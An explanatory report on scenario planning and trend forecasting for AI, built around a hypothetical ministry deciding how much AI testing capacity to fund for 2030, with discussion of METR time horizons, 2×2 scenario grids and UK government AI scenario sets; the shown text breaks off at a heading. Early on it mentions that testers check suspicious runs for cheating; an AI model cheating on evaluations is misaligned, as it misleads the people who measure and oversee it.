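# Discrete Scenario Branches and Continuous Trends in Long-Range Planning for AI

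## What do scenarios and trend forecasts each tell a planner?

People who plan years ahead for artificial intelligence (AI) describe its future mainly through scenarios and forecasts. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually given without a probability. One might begin, "AI progress stalls in 2028 because new chips cost too much." A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen, definite enough for someone to check later, such as "there is a 70% chance that an AI system passes this exam by the end of 2028". A forecast is meant to describe a likely outcome, while a scenario can describe an unlikely one, a difference that OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, treats as fundamental.

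### One question, answered twice

Suppose a ministry has to decide now how much AI testing capacity to fund for 2030. Testers give a new AI model a large set of tasks to find out what it can do. At METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, staff launch six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all, and several people then check suspicious runs for cheating, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Testing one model takes at least a week or two.

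Using scenarios, the ministry's team might write three short accounts of 2030. In Plateau, the best models are little better than those of 2026, dozens of firms sell close copies of them, and testers do routine checks in bulk. In Steady Climb, models complete projects that take a skilled person months, and testers spend most of their money inventing tests that are hard enough. In Take-off, AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and companies keep the strongest ones in-house, so the ministry could have a thousand testers without access to the models they need to test. The team doesn't assign odds to the accounts. It looks for measures that would make sense in all three, and perhaps settles on a modest permanent staff plus a legal right to inspect unreleased models. The team still has no budget figure for 2030, but it has noticed that access could matter more than money.

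To answer with a trend, the ministry needs something to measure. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes for a 50% success rate. A trend is the path of such a quantity over time, which a forecaster can extend at a stated growth rate. For example, a quantity that grows 3.3-fold a year has a doubling time, the time it takes to double, of seven months.

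METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Growth since 2024 has been faster, about tenfold a year according to *METR time horizons*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

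If the horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026 and grows by a factor *g* each year for four years, it reaches 16 × *g*⁴ hours. The 16-hour starting point is probably too low. METR added a warning in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the best models may well be past that mark. Suppose the ministry's forecaster gives a 10% chance that *g* is below 3.3, a 10% chance that it is above 10, and even odds that it is above or below 5. The rates 3.3 and 10 come from the estimates above; the probabilities and the 5 are invented for the example.

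| Position in the range | Growth per year | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2030 | Horizon passes one working month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 1,900 hours (about 1 working year) | late 2028 |
| Median | 5-fold | 5 months | 10,000 hours (5 working years) | mid-2028 |
| 90th percentile | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 160,000 hours (80 working years) | end of 2027 |

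The median, here five working years, is the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The outer rows mark a probability range, which is a span of values with a stated chance of containing the outcome. The forecaster sees an 80% chance that the 2030 horizon lies between one and 80 working years.

The ministry can't set an exact budget from that range, but it should pay for a replacement for METR's method of timing tasks soon, whichever growth rate turns out to be right. METR finds out how long most of its tasks take by paying people to do them. If the ministry wanted 30 tasks at the horizon, with three people attempting each, it would buy 1,440 hours of work today, or roughly nine months of one person's time. At the slow end of the range in 2030, it would buy 85 person-years, in attempts that last a year each. Nobody will run a test that way. Even month-long attempts are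 awkward, and the table's last column gives the dates when those begin. The ministry could not have learned from the table that it should worry about access.

Most of the spread comes from the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the ministry's table, changing the starting value by a factor of 2.3 moves the dates by four to eight months. Assuming tenfold rather than 3.3-fold growth raises the 2030 horizon by a factor of more than 80.

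### Where scenario planning came from

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. *The Use of Scenarios*, an early account of the method from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, defines scenarios as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. It recommends them mainly to counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the year 2000 as 1965 with small changes. Branching was already part of the method, as the analyst gets a feeling for the points where critical choices split the story and then explores each path.

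The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought scenario planning into business. In 1965 it installed a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead, but its managers soon found that many commitments ran longer than that. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French subsidiary, tried scenarios instead, as he recounts in *Scenarios* (1985). The French team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four futures. These didn't help because each one pointed to an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. A more careful set of four scenarios in London also failed to influence Shell's top managers.

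Wack argued that such scenarios only attach numbers to an uncertainty everyone already knows about, such as whether oil will cost $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. He thought the useful work was to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood downstream is predetermined, and a planner can say on which day it will reach each city. Shell's planners took this approach to the oil-producing countries, asking what each would want. Iran's reserves were due to shrink, so it had good reason to stop expanding output and push up prices.

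*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that by 1972 Shell's scenarios included a shift of power from oil consumers to producers and cuts in production. The oil embargo came in 1973, and this success made the reputation of scenario planning. Wack's article claims that Shell's managers were ready for the event, though not for its timing. Wilkinson and Kupers both formerly worked at Shell. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the episode, is less admiring and says that Shell also used its scenarios strategically, to answer arguments about oil from the exporting countries and from the Club of Rome, a group known for its warnings about limits to growth.

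### Plausible or probable

Kahn's American successors came to attach likelihoods to their scenarios, while a French school of the same period focused more on which future people ought to want. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland knew both traditions and followed neither. They asked only that a scenario be plausible. At first Wack accepted any story that logic couldn't rule out, which produced too many stories, but plausibility remained the test. Most scenario planners since have followed Shell's approach. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still presents the method as a way to prepare for several futures without trying to predict one.

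Scenarios leave out the odds that a planner would like to have, partly for a social reason. Executives can discuss an unwelcome future as a story without anyone having to defend it as a position. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde's *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* gives more theoretical reasons. Probabilities have to add up to 100% over a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and Shell's planners thought that nobody could write such a list for the distant future. The paper also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote "We simply do not know" about the price of copper twenty years ahead.

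Its other argument is that a probability alone doesn't reflect how much evidence it is based on. For example, a woman might know two tennis players well and judge them evenly matched, but know nothing about the players in another match. She might give each player a 50% chance in both matches, yet bet on only one of the matches.

The objection about lists is weaker against a forecast of a single quantity. The time horizon in 2030 will be some number of hours, so a range over hours covers every outcome unless the measure itself breaks down. But the objection applies fully to odds on named scenarios. If the ministry gave Plateau 40%, Steady Climb 35% and Take-off 25%, the odds would add up to 100% and leave no probability for a future that nobody wrote down.

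Readers can still assign their own odds to scenarios when planners give none. By the mid-1970s Shell usually offered three scenarios, and managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 two became the norm. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think the field has made too much of the distinction between plausibility and probability. The ministry's team might agree, since leaving a story out as implausible is already a rough judgement of probability.

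### Keeping score

Forecasters assign probabilities to events and then check them against what happened. They still widely use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters can also check their ranges, since over many questions their 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time.

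Wack replied that forecasts fail when people need them most. He cites Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who tracked the best-known American economic forecasters from 1970 and found that they were successful for more than half of the period but made four large errors, mostly around recessions and turns in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the US economy growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. A forecast that extends an AI trend to 2030 could miss as badly. But Wack could make this point only because the forecasters had written down numbers.

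Scenario planners have no comparable record. Chermack and colleagues, who advocate scenario planning, concede that the field lacks standard objective criteria for a good scenario. They cite a study of 24 large Australian companies that found many treat the climate scenarios in their public reports as a disclosure exercise, and only some could show a concrete change in investment or risk management. They also describe NASA's Johnson Space Center, where leaders in 2006 rejected scenarios that gave commercial spaceflight a large role, because many thought it unrealistic. The centre later formed partnerships with industry like those the scenarios had described. The case supports the method, but it rests on the account of a long-serving insider, and no one can say what the centre would have done without the scenarios.

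The forecasters' advantage is also smaller for the ministry than it sounds, because nobody can score a forecast for 2030 until 2030. Until then, the ministry has to rely on the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions.

### Deep uncertainty

Both camps say their methods suit the hardest cases, those of deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how the main forces in a system relate to each other and how to value the results. The ministry's question involves all of these disagreements. For example, experts differ on whether AI systems that speed up AI research will make the trend steeper, and officials differ on how bad an unused testing centre would be compared with an undetected danger.

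Scenario planners conclude that probabilities do not belong here. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) consider how many field vehicles an army would need in 2025, a problem similar to the ministry's. They warn against averaging a plan's results across scenarios, since each scenario is a possible future and the differences between them are not noise. In this report's table, the mean of the one, five and 80 working-year horizons is about 29, which is not close to any of them. Planning for the worst case also misleads, because it can inflate the resources required.

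*Deep Uncertainty*, a short text for risk analysts, reports that many analysts on the other side believe two tools are enough for most kinds of uncertainty: subjective probability (a number for one's own degree of belief) and careful checks on how the answer changes with the assumptions. For the ministry, that means using a wide range and rechecking the growth rate.

A range around a trend forecast can show uncertainty about a number without showing that people disagree about what the number means. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that the trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks AI can handle. METR says that its tasks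 are much cleaner than most paid work.

### The charge against named branches

Plateau, Steady Climb and Take-off are stories about three different worlds with different problems. On the chart they are three growth rates, roughly 1, 3.3 and 10, but the real rate could be 2 or 6, or could change in 2028. Scenario planners disagree about whether to read crossed axes as a grid of exclusive boxes or as continuous scales with a few sample points marked on them. Official sets of AI futures, such as those of the UK government and the OECD, also consist of a few named cases.

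The objection is that such names and boundaries make a planner see separate worlds where there is one quantity that can take any value. The planner would then prepare for the three cases and neglect the values between them, or wait for a sign of which world had arrived while the number kept climbing. The Hudson Institute text partly concedes this, noting that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out. In defence of scenarios, some of what matters to the ministry does come in separate states. For example, the law either lets the ministry's testers see unreleased models or it does not.

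## What separates a scenario grid from a scenario frame?

Planners who want a small set of scenarios usually build it with the 2×2 matrix, a workshop method that crosses two uncertain factors to get four futures. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) reports that consultants had by then made it the default for all their scenario work. It credits the method to Wack at Shell and its popularity to books by Schwartz and van der Heijden. Schultz, Crews and Lum credit Ogilvy instead in *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems* (2012). When Wack's French team used the format to develop four futures for gas and oil, the results were no help to Shell.

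The finished drawing is two crossing lines that divide a page into four quarters. The quarters could represent four separate worlds, or parts of one continuous space in which the planners have described a few points. Planners often don't specify which, although the answer determines whether it makes sense to ask how likely each scenario is.

### Four stories from two axes

The ministry that has to fund AI testing for 2030 could use the method too. Its team would start by listing drivers, the factors that could shape the outcome. The list might include how capable AI systems become, how widely firms adopt them, whether the law lets testers see unreleased models, and how fast the population ages. In *Polyscene* (2026), which treats scenario writing as a planning problem for a computer, the most important drivers are those whose values distinguish one future from another.

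Next the team ranks the drivers. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) suggests scoring each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty. For example, capability might score 5 for impact and 1 for certainty, adoption 5 and 2, legal access 4 and 2, and ageing 2 and 5. Planners call a driver with high impact and low certainty a critical uncertainty. In UNDP's guide, certainty means how much the people in the room agree about where a driver is heading, so a team that shares a mistaken belief about a driver would score it as certain and drop it. UNDP warns against overconfidence, but a team can't detect it from the scores.

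The team then picks two critical uncertainties as axes. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), which the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) publishes for civil servants, recommends starting from at least ten uncertainties. The axes should be independent of each other, for example one technological and one social. In GO-Science's facilitation worksheet, participants choose them by vote in a session of 45 to 60 minutes. In the ministry, participants choose capability and adoption, and legal access falls one point short.

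Each axis needs two ends. For capability, the team uses the time horizon at the end of 2030, which runs from one working year (1,900 hours) to 80 working years (160,000 hours). These are the 10th and 90th percentiles of its forecaster's range. For adoption, it uses the share of firms that let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act without a person approving each step, from 10% to 90%. Lines at 10,000 hours and 50% divide the grid into four boxes. All the adoption figures are invented.

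| Box | Time horizon | Firms that let agents act alone | Work for the ministry's testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storeroom | Under 10,000 hours | Under half | Check a few products for a few customers |
| Workshop | Under 10,000 hours | Over half | Check how thousands of firms use similar agents |
| Showroom | Over 10,000 hours | Under half | Examine very strong models that few firms have deployed |
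| Factory | Over 10,000 hours | Over half | Examine very strong models already at work everywhere |

GO-Science asks for names that share a theme and are neutral, so that a team doesn't give its favourite future the attractive label. The worksheet allows 15 minutes to fill in each box. The team writes the stories last. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the eight-stage version by Wright and Cairns (2011), in which each story needs key events, an order for them, and an account of who does what and why.

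In one possible Showroom story, AI agents at a chain of clinics mistakenly change the drug doses of several hundred patients in 2028, and insurers stop covering firms that let agents act alone. The models keep improving. By the end of 2030, the best complete projects that would take a skilled person decades, but their makers use them mostly in-house, and only one firm in ten lets an agent work unsupervised.

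### Two readings of the same sheet

In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method: Grid or frames?*, Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014) contrast two ways that scenario planners interpret the matrix. Both interpretations occur within the school of planners that judges scenarios by their plausibility. Ramírez and Wilkinson weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each and argue that the method is harder than it looks, because planners choose between the interpretations without noticing.

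Strictly defined, a scenario grid is a set of boxes that each represent a separate future, exactly one of which comes true. A scenario frame has continuous scales as its axes, and its scenarios are sample points on those scales. The actual future may fall anywhere on them or keep moving.

Practical guides tend to mix the grid and the frame. GO-Science's instructions describe every axis as "a continuum", but the worksheet has participants draw four numbered squares and fill them in one at a time. The toolkit also says that no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will. UNDP's approach is closer to the grid, since each quadrant becomes a distinct scenario. *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide from the European arts and research network FoAM, is closer to the frame. It describes one critical uncertainty as a line, two as a matrix and three as a volume, and says that reality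 tends to fall in a cross-section of the four quadrants.

Professionals don't agree on this either. In *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) describe two years of observing futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. Scenario theorists often say that the axes bring people with different views of the future into line, but at the institute they did not. The futurists understood the purpose of the axes in three different ways, which the researchers call "backbone", "building scaffold" and "foundation". The metaphors suggest a real disagreement, since builders remove a scaffold when they finish but leave the foundation in place. This one institute may have been unusual, but its futurists did this for a living, and a ministry team that chooses its axes in an hour probably won't agree any better.

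### Regions have probabilities and points do not

Each box in a scenario grid is a region, and the four regions cover the whole plane without overlapping, provided the team decides which boxes include the dividing lines. The four probabilities must therefore add up to 100%. If capability and adoption are independent and each is equally likely to end up on either side of its line, every box has a probability of 25%.

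That 25% is the probability of the whole box, not of the story written for it. The Showroom box contains every future with a long horizon and cautious firms, but the Showroom story also requires a scandal at some clinics and insurers changing their minds, so it must be much less likely. A box can also contain futures that contradict its story. If AI progress stalled and the horizon stayed near 16 hours, as in the ministry's earlier Plateau scenario, the outcome would fall in the Storeroom or Workshop box, even though both stories describe agents that can finish a year-long project.

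In a frame, Showroom is a point with a horizon of 160,000 hours and adoption of 10%. Any exact point on a continuous scale has zero probability, so the question of how likely Showroom is has no useful answer until someone specifies which nearby futures count as Showroom.

One obvious rule assigns each future to the nearest scenario, but which one is nearest depends on how the team measures distance. On the capability axis, the scenarios sit at 1,900 and 160,000 hours. The halfway point is about 81,000 hours if distance is measured in hours, and about 17,400 if it is measured in doublings, which suit a quantity that grows by multiplication. The forecaster gives only three percentiles, so the chances below come from filling the gaps with half a bell curve on each side of the median, on the doubling scale.

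| Rule for counting a future as "high capability" | Dividing line | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the forecaster's median | 10,000 hours | 50% |
| Nearer the high scenario, in doublings | 17,400 hours | 40% |
| Nearer the high scenario, in hours | 81,000 hours | 17% |

The forecast is the same in every row, but an official who hears that high capability has a 17% chance would probably plan differently from one who hears 50%. The two figures differ only because of a rule that may never appear in the document.

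A stricter rule would count only futures that resemble a scenario, say with a horizon within a factor of two of the scenario's and adoption within ten percentage points. If adoption is equally likely to be any percentage, regardless of capability, the four scenarios together capture about 12% of the probability. This matters little to a team that wants to rehearse a few contrasting situations, but the team couldn't treat the four as a list of what may happen.

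A planner who treats scenarios as a frame can consistently refuse to give them probabilities. The refusal is harder to defend for a grid. Shell's planners objected that nobody could write a complete list of mutually exclusive futures, but anyone who says that exactly one of four boxes will come true has written such a list. They might still think the evidence is too thin for a number, but that is a different objection. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, by Ramírez and Selin, treats whether to assign probabilities as one of several choices of method, and the choice between grid and frame settles much of that question.

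### A future on the boundary

The grid can put similar outcomes in different boxes and very different outcomes in the same one. If the horizon grows fivefold a year, less than five days of progress separate a 2030 horizon of 9,900 hours from one of 10,100. With cautious firms, however, those two outcomes fall in different boxes, Storeroom and Showroom. A horizon of 160,000 hours is nearly 21 months of progress beyond 10,100, but the two share a box.

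Measurement error makes this worse. An error in METR's human completion times could shift its horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so if the line is at 10,000 hours, any reading between about 4,300 and 23,000 hours could belong on the other side. The ministry's forecast implies a 39% chance that the 2030 horizon falls in that range, where the ministry could measure the horizon and still not know which box it was in.

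Workshop participants run into the same difficulty with sticky notes. Roth and colleagues point out that in the Wright and Cairns illustration, some of the notes describing the four futures sit on the dividing lines. The people who placed them presumably thought they fitted both sides.

A frame has no lines, so nothing can fall on one, but it also doesn't help an official who has to act differently on each side of a threshold. If a law requires the ministry to hire 50 more testers once horizons pass 10,000 hours, the grid describes the official's situation better than the frame does, because the law created that line. Lines cause trouble when they exist only because the team had to divide the sheet somewhere.

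### A future that changes boxes

In the ministry's example, the horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026. If it grows tenfold a year, it crosses 10,000 hours in the autumn of 2029. If adoption climbs more slowly, it passes 50% in the middle of 2030. The country is then in Storeroom until the autumn of 2029, in Showroom for about eight months, and in Factory by the end of 2030, so the answer to "Which scenario came true?" depends on when someone asks.

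If a grid describes a single date, such as 31 December 2030, exactly one box is correct and the probabilities again add up to 100%. But the country could reach the same box by different routes. If most firms had started trusting agents in 2028, it would have reached Factory through Workshop instead of Showroom, with firms putting each new model straight into systems they already let run unsupervised. The ministry would prepare very differently for the two routes, because the one through Showroom gives testers eight months with the strongest models before most firms depend on them, while the one through Workshop gives them no time at all.

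The team could keep the history by recording which box the country is in at the end of each year from 2027 to 2030. Four boxes on four dates make 256 possible routes. If neither measure ever falls, only 25 remain, and the team would still have to write a story for each. But adoption could well fall, as it would after the clinic scandal.

The frame is more natural here, since a moving future is a line across the plane. But a scenario that marks one point for 2030 shows no more of the route than a box does. Both readings also have a practical problem, because the team chose its axes to show 2030 and today's 16 hours lies far outside them. At the median growth rate the horizon reaches even the low end of the axis only at the end of 2029, and at tenfold growth it doesn't pass 10,000 hours until autumn 2029. At either pace the country spends almost three years in Storeroom or Workshop. GO-Science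 says that working through scenarios helps people recognise early warning signs, but the ministry would get little warning from asking which box it was in and would learn more from the growth rate.

### Axes that rise together

Firms will probably trust agents more as the agents improve. If so, the two axes are correlated, and futures crowd into Storeroom and Factory. How far depends on the correlation, a number that is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. For two quantities that follow a joint bell curve, with dividing lines at their medians, the chance that both end up high is

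1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*) / 2π

where *ρ* is the correlation and arcsin is in radians. The chance that both end up low is the same, and the other two boxes share the rest equally.

| Correlation | Storeroom and Factory, each | Workshop and Showroom, each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 5% |

Wright and Cairns, quoted by Roth and colleagues, say that if a team finds one of the four combinations implausible, the two factors aren't independent. The team may then merge them and use a third factor as the second axis. That is sensible when a box is truly empty. But at a correlation of 0.8, Showroom still has a one in ten chance, which a team working without percentages could easily call implausible. Merging capability and adoption into a single axis of "AI progress" would remove Showroom, the box in which the strongest models stay with their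 makers. The ministry would then lose the scenario that best shows why legal access matters.

The remedy also conflates correlated axes with nearly empty boxes. Every box can have a respectable share even when the axes are correlated, as the row for 0.5 shows. Boxes can also be almost empty when the axes are unrelated. If the team moved the capability line up to 160,000 hours, for example, Showroom and Factory would have a combined share of 10%.

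UNDP tells teams to choose drivers that are independent of each other. But it also says that drivers with many interdependencies often have the highest impact, and it lists interdependence among the questions for narrowing the choice. A team that chooses drivers for their impact will therefore tend to pick axes that are not independent, such as capability and adoption.

Correlated axes cause no logical problem in a frame. The team can place its points where it expects futures to cluster, perhaps three along the diagonal from Storeroom to Factory and one off it. But the points don't show how probable each scenario is, so readers can't tell the likely ones from the outlier unless the team identifies them.

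### A third factor left out

Legal access to unreleased models missed a place on the sheet by one point. The grid is still formally valid without it, because each box contains futures with and without access, so the four boxes cover every future and their probabilities still add up. But the advice gets worse, because one box now calls for opposite budgets. A ministry in Factory needs many more testers if it has legal access, while without access the testers it already has may be idle.

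The omission is harder to spot in the frame. Every story has to assume something about access, even if its writer doesn't mention it. If all four writers take access for granted, their stories will look different from one another but share an assumption about a factor that the frame leaves out.

Roth and colleagues complain that in the standard method a third factor can only replace one of the first two. To include it, they turn every factor into what they call a true distinction, one whose two sides exclude each other and cover every case. Three such factors give eight scenarios, and each further factor doubles the number.

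Roth and colleagues apply this to Bodrožić and Adler's (2022) 2×2 of digital transformation. One axis runs from an active, system-building state to a laissez-faire one, the other from management by business process to management by collaboration. They argue that neither pair is a true distinction, because a country might have both poles of a pair or neither. Treating each of the four poles as its own yes-or-no factor gives 16 combinations. The published matrix shows four and omits the other 12, including the one in which all four factors are present.

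Some axes in the official guides fail the same check. UNDP's example for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". Rapid but uneven adoption has no place on that axis, although it is at least as easy to imagine. GO-Science's worksheet has a pandemic axis with a short pandemic, decisive responses, fast vaccine development and no recurrence at one end, and the reverse of all four at the other. That axis has no place for a fast vaccine in a badly organised country. Each axis looks like a single factor but combines more than one, which brings a third factor into the grid.

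The ministry's axes qualify as yes-or-no factors, since a horizon is either above 10,000 hours or it isn't. Roth and colleagues dislike sliding scales in scenario design, but turning a scale into a yes-or-no factor requires a dividing line, which brings back the boundary problem. Their approach fixes the list of scenarios but doesn't show that discrete scenarios were the right choice.

A scenario grid also produces a great many scenarios. GO-Science's ten critical uncertainties, with two outcomes each, would make 1,024. In *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a formal framework for strategic scenarios, the number grows rapidly with each added actor and option, and the rules that reduce it may remove unlikely, high-impact events, which are a testing ministry's main concern. FoAM suggests several separate matrices when there are more than three uncertainties, but ten uncertainties can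 be paired in 45 ways. Roth and colleagues accept that a 2×2 will do in many cases, if it consists of true distinctions.

Their most useful addition may be the "null scenario", in which none of the chosen factors plays a key role. For the ministry, that could be a court ruling in 2029 that every AI product needs a state certificate, however capable it is and however few firms use it. The ministry's testers would be overwhelmed for a reason that appears on neither axis. An ordinary 2×2 has no box for this scenario because, although it covers every value of capability and adoption, it is built on the assumption that those two factors are the ones that matter.

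### Three separate distinctions

Arguments about grids and frames often mix up three questions, and an answer to one of them doesn't settle the others.

A variable is discrete or continuous depending on the values it can take. The time horizon can take any value, while a law granting access has either passed or not. Scenarios are exclusive if no two of their descriptions can be true together, and overlapping otherwise. The ministry's boxes are exclusive although the scales beneath them are continuous, so proving that AI progress is smooth doesn't refute a grid with clearly drawn regions. Discrete events aren't necessarily exclusive either, since a chip embargo and a law on access are both yes-or-no events that can happen in the same year.

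Scenarios can also overlap when the unit of analysis is large enough to include groups in different scenarios. By 2030, software firms might be in Factory and hospitals in Showroom, with national adoption at 50%, a figure that falls on the dividing line and describes neither group. GO-Science's remark that parts of different futures will come true fits this case well. The scenarios then can't be given probabilities that add up to 100% unless someone restates them as claims about the whole country.

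Scenarios also differ in whether they describe an end state or a path. Kahn's hypothetical sequence of events is a path, and the narratives in *Polyscene* are plans in the technical sense, chains of steps starting from the present. A 2×2 begins with end states, so a team that stops after filling in the boxes has no paths to them. The paths are added only when someone writes the stories. FoAM's guide includes a question to prompt this, about how the world evolved from the present to the particular future.

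Paths can be discrete or continuous too. A time horizon that grows fivefold a year follows a smooth path, while a sequence of court rulings creates sharp turns, and two histories that were identical until a ruling can differ completely afterwards. Both kinds of path appear in writing about AI, sometimes in the same document. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes GO-Science's five AI scenarios for 2030. Readers would need to know what kind of thing each scenario in a set like this is before giving any of them a probability.

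## How do official scenario sets for AI divide up the future?

The UK government has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published one. None of the three includes probabilities. All of them mix exclusive categories with continuous scales, so only some of their parts could sensibly be given probabilities.

### The first UK set

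The earlier set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dates from the months around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. With help from over 70 experts, the team collected 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can get access, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, these are AI systems that only answer requests under human supervision and an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can set its own goals. AGI here means roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work.

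Five axes with two ends each make 32 combinations, whereas the ministry's 2×2 grid has four. The team compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes and removed combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. There are 40 such pairs of outcomes, and rejecting one removes eight combinations. Rejecting four pairs can be enough to leave 13 combinations, which is how many survived. Experts then voted, narrowing the list to five that seemed diverse and interesting enough.

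GO-Science calls its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification". It needed them to shorten the list of possible scenarios before restoring the detail. Each finished scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, and only 13 of the 25 scores are a 1 or a 5, while four are a 3. "AI Wild West", in which many different actors run moderately capable systems, scores 3 on both capability and use, so a reader can't tell which of the 32 original combinations it came from.

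All five scenarios score 3 or lower on global cooperation. GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures to give officials problems to test their policies on, so the low scores are not a forecast of bad relations between countries. GO-Science also says that a better future than any of the five is possible.

### Six scales in the 2026 set

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated the set in June 2026. It has six axes, because reviewers wanted job losses separated from adoption. The old axis ran together how widely people use AI and what AI does to their work, much as UNDP's example ran together fast adoption and fair adoption. The new scores are:

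| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores are rough judgements. For example, GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in the annex comparing the old and new sets. A 1 or a 5 marks the edge of what the team thinks plausible for 2030, so even a 1 on capability means systems well beyond those of 2026.

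GO-Science describes the five scenarios as "not mutually exclusive" because the real future will have elements of each and may move from one to another. The full descriptions do exclude one another, since a country can't score both 1 and 3 on adoption at the same date. But their elements can be combined, which is how scenarios work as a frame.

The scenarios in this frame are far apart. Six scales with five steps each allow 15,625 combinations, and only about 8% of them are within one step of a scenario on all six scales. Many of the others are implausible, such as the weakest AI causing the most job losses.

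The set does, though, leave out one plausible future that matters to the testing ministry. Every scenario that scores 3 or more on capability scores at least 4 on adoption, so none matches Showroom, the box in the ministry's grid where very strong models exist but few firms deploy them. GO-Science concedes in its list of limitations that high capability could coexist with low adoption, for instance if access is restricted or if laws and habits hinder deployment.

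### Three boxes for capability

GO-Science treats the capability axis differently from the other five. It groups its scenarios into three trajectories, according to whether progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe what AI can do in nearly the same words and differ on everything else. Capability is the easiest axis to connect to a measured trend, but the scenarios use only three points on its five-point scale, with none scoring 2 or 4.

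As rates of progress, the three trajectories cover every possibility without overlapping. Progress must be slower than the trend, in line with it or faster, provided someone defines how close counts as "in line". Each trajectory could be assigned a probability, as could each of the ministry's four boxes.

But GO-Science also defines each trajectory by a level of AI capability. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the slow trajectory, matches most people at most tasks in the middle one, and outperforms experts at virtually all tasks in the fast one. These levels leave gaps, since AI that outperformed experts at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would be past the middle level but short of the fast one.

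The rate and the level of progress can also conflict, because a slowdown that comes late enough would be "slowed" by its rate and "continued" by its level. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. GO-Science reports that the time horizon had already reached 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would be nearly 120 hours at the start of 2028 and about 350 hours, or two working months, at the end of that year. The later figure fits the middle trajectory, where AI completes tasks that take a month or longer. The scenarios aren't necessarily wrong, because GO-Science warns that its trajectories don't simply extrapolate this one measure.

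GO-Science recognizes the problem with thresholds in one case, AGI. It advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI because people disagree about exactly where that threshold is, and AI could transform society before reaching it.

### The OECD's four speeds

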